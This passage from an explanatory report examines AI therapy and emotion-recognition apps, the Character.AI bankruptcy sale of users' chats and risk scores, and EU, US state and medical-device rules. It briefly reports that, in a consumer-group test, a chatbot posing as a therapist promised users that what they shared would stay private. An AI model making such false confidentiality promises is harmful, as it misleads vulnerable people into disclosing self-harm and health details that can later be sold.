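Clients should also be able to see what the program inferred and what it did in response, for example "I suggested a breathing exercise because you sounded tense." It may be best to show this after the session, since a live display would distract almost anyone. When a client corrects an estimate, the correction should replace it in the notes and in later prompts. Crisis checks are a harder case. A program could keep checking what the client says for signs of suicide risk even after the client has turned off emotion estimates, provided it told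 the client so at the start.

### The sale of Character.AI

Promises about data can also fail when a company runs out of money. The chatbot company Character.AI is in bankruptcy and selling its platform. The sale as first proposed covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

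*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the records for sale include chats in which people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. They also include risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. A virtual therapist would produce inferred records of this kind.

Users had reason to expect their data to stay private. Constantin quotes the privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that, in a test by two consumer groups, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

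In November, forty-two attorneys general argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that are sensitive or that users wrote as minors. They also objected that the proposed contract did not limit how the buyer could use, keep or resell the data, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The buyer would not have to honour requests to delete the data, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

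That contract was for $10 million. The same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, then won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company answered some of the criticism in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It says the sale is not to a data buyer, and that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts and the associated data will not transfer.

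The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose their histories, but it could have asked adults whether they wanted theirs to move. The limit for under-18s may also protect fewer chats than the attorneys general wanted, because it appears to depend on the account holder's age. It might not cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 18, or a child who gave a false age. The buyer's stated commitment to high privacy standards will be easier to enforce if the court writes it into an order.

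As of 5 December 2026, the data has not passed to the buyer. The court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that contradict a company's privacy policy, and a judge may need advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman before approving one. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), citing North Carolina's attorney general, reports that the court has ordered an ombudsman's review of this sale.

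A virtual therapist's archive could be even more intimate, because it might include video of the client crying as well as their words. The company could not sell these recordings if it never received them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A program that works only from the transcript falls outside this definition, even if the transcript is very private. The Act's emotion rules would not cover PAIR and Mind Companion, but they probably would cover Tessa, which checks voice and video for distress. The Act's recitals also class tiredness and pain as physical states rather than emotions, so a system built only to detect tiredness in a voice might not count as emotion recognition.

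The Act treats these systems in three ways:

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, Article 5(1)(f) | No inferring of emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform, Article 50 | Whoever deploys the system must tell people that it is operating on them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules, Annex III | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and suitable accuracy | 2 December 2027 |

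Emotion recognition that the EU AI Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to the date given in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment kept the duty to tell people when a system reads their emotions, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. So for the next year, an app in the EU must tell clients that it reads their emotions but doesn't yet have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. The duty to inform doesn't require the app to show clients what it inferred.

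One reason for the ban is that emotion inference has limited reliability and doesn't generalise well, as Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes. These limits apply equally at home and in a clinic. Work and education differ because employers and schools have power over the people they monitor.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* limit the medical exception to genuinely therapeutic uses and exclude general monitoring of stress or burnout at work.

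The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives clients more control over their data. A private app will usually need explicit consent to process information about mental health, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Clients can ask for a copy of their data, request deletion and have errors corrected, though it is less clear how a client would prove that a sadness score of 0.6 is wrong. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, which should help protect inferred moods.

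### Illinois and other US states

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy, including through AI. It also prohibits them from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or "detect emotions or mental states".

The ban on detecting emotions is therefore a rule for professionals. An Illinois psychologist who used software to read emotions from clients' faces during video sessions would break it, even if the psychologist checked every estimate. The clause does not target companies with no licensed staff, whose legal position depends on whether they offer therapy at all. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, but exempts public self-help materials that don't claim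 to offer therapy. It is debatable whether a program that talks to users and watches them counts as self-help material. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

Nevada's 2025 law also depends heavily on how a company presents its product. It prohibits AI providers from claiming or implying that their system can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Utah's law of the same year is harder to avoid by relabelling a product, because it covers generative chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. These chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and with some exceptions their suppliers may not sell or share what users typed or their identifiable health information.

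Other state laws apply whether or not anyone mentions therapy:

- California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers programs that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. They need a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.
- California's general privacy law counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information, though it applies only to businesses above certain thresholds.
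- Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. Selling it requires a separate signed authorisation.
- Illinois's older biometric privacy law requires written consent before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. It may not reach an emotion recogniser that can't identify anyone.

Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer data law and other state laws, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, usually doesn't cover apps that people download for themselves, because it applies to health providers, insurers and their contractors.

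### Medical device regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use. A program intended to treat depression is a device. Under its general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, the FDA generally leaves low-risk products alone if they claim only to help with things like relaxation or managing stress. An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss what evidence and monitoring generative AI devices for mental health would need. The agency had authorised no such devices at that point, and the committee's advice is not binding.

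The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in February 2025. Under the guidance, software must have a medical purpose and enough functionality to count as a medical device. A digital leaflet, for example, lacks the functionality. A program that interprets a client's face and composes a reply would easily meet the second requirement, so its status depends on its purpose. Advertising counts as evidence of purpose, so a disclaimer won't help much if the program is advertised as a treatment for anxiety.

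### A "wellness" app that reads faces and voices

Suppose a company sells an app that talks with people about their worries, estimates their emotions from camera and microphone data, and remembers earlier conversations. The company calls the app "wellness support" and says it does not provide therapy.

| Rule | Does it reach the app? | Does the label matter? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to inform | Yes | No |
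| EU high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | No |
| EU ban | If an employer, school or university provides the app | Yes, "wellness" weakens the medical exception |
| GDPR | Yes | No |
| Illinois therapy law | Arguable | Yes |
| Nevada | If the company implies that it offers professional care | Yes |
| Utah | If a reasonable person would expect help with a mental health condition | Only partly |
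| California companion law | Probably, since the app maintains a relationship | No |
| Washington health data law | Yes | No |
| FDA and MHRA device rules | If its purpose is medical | Yes, though other claims count too |

Laws on therapy and medical devices give companies a reason to avoid clinical language, even if their app has the same conversations with users as a product marketed as a therapist. A person with depression may then get an app that no regulator has checked for safety or benefit.

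In the EU, the same label can work against the company. If a university offers the app to its students, the law bans inferring their emotions from face and voice unless the purpose is medical, and the company has already said it isn't. To use the exception, the company would have to present the app as treatment and meet the rules for medical devices. Alternatively, it could analyze only the students' words, which the ban does not cover.
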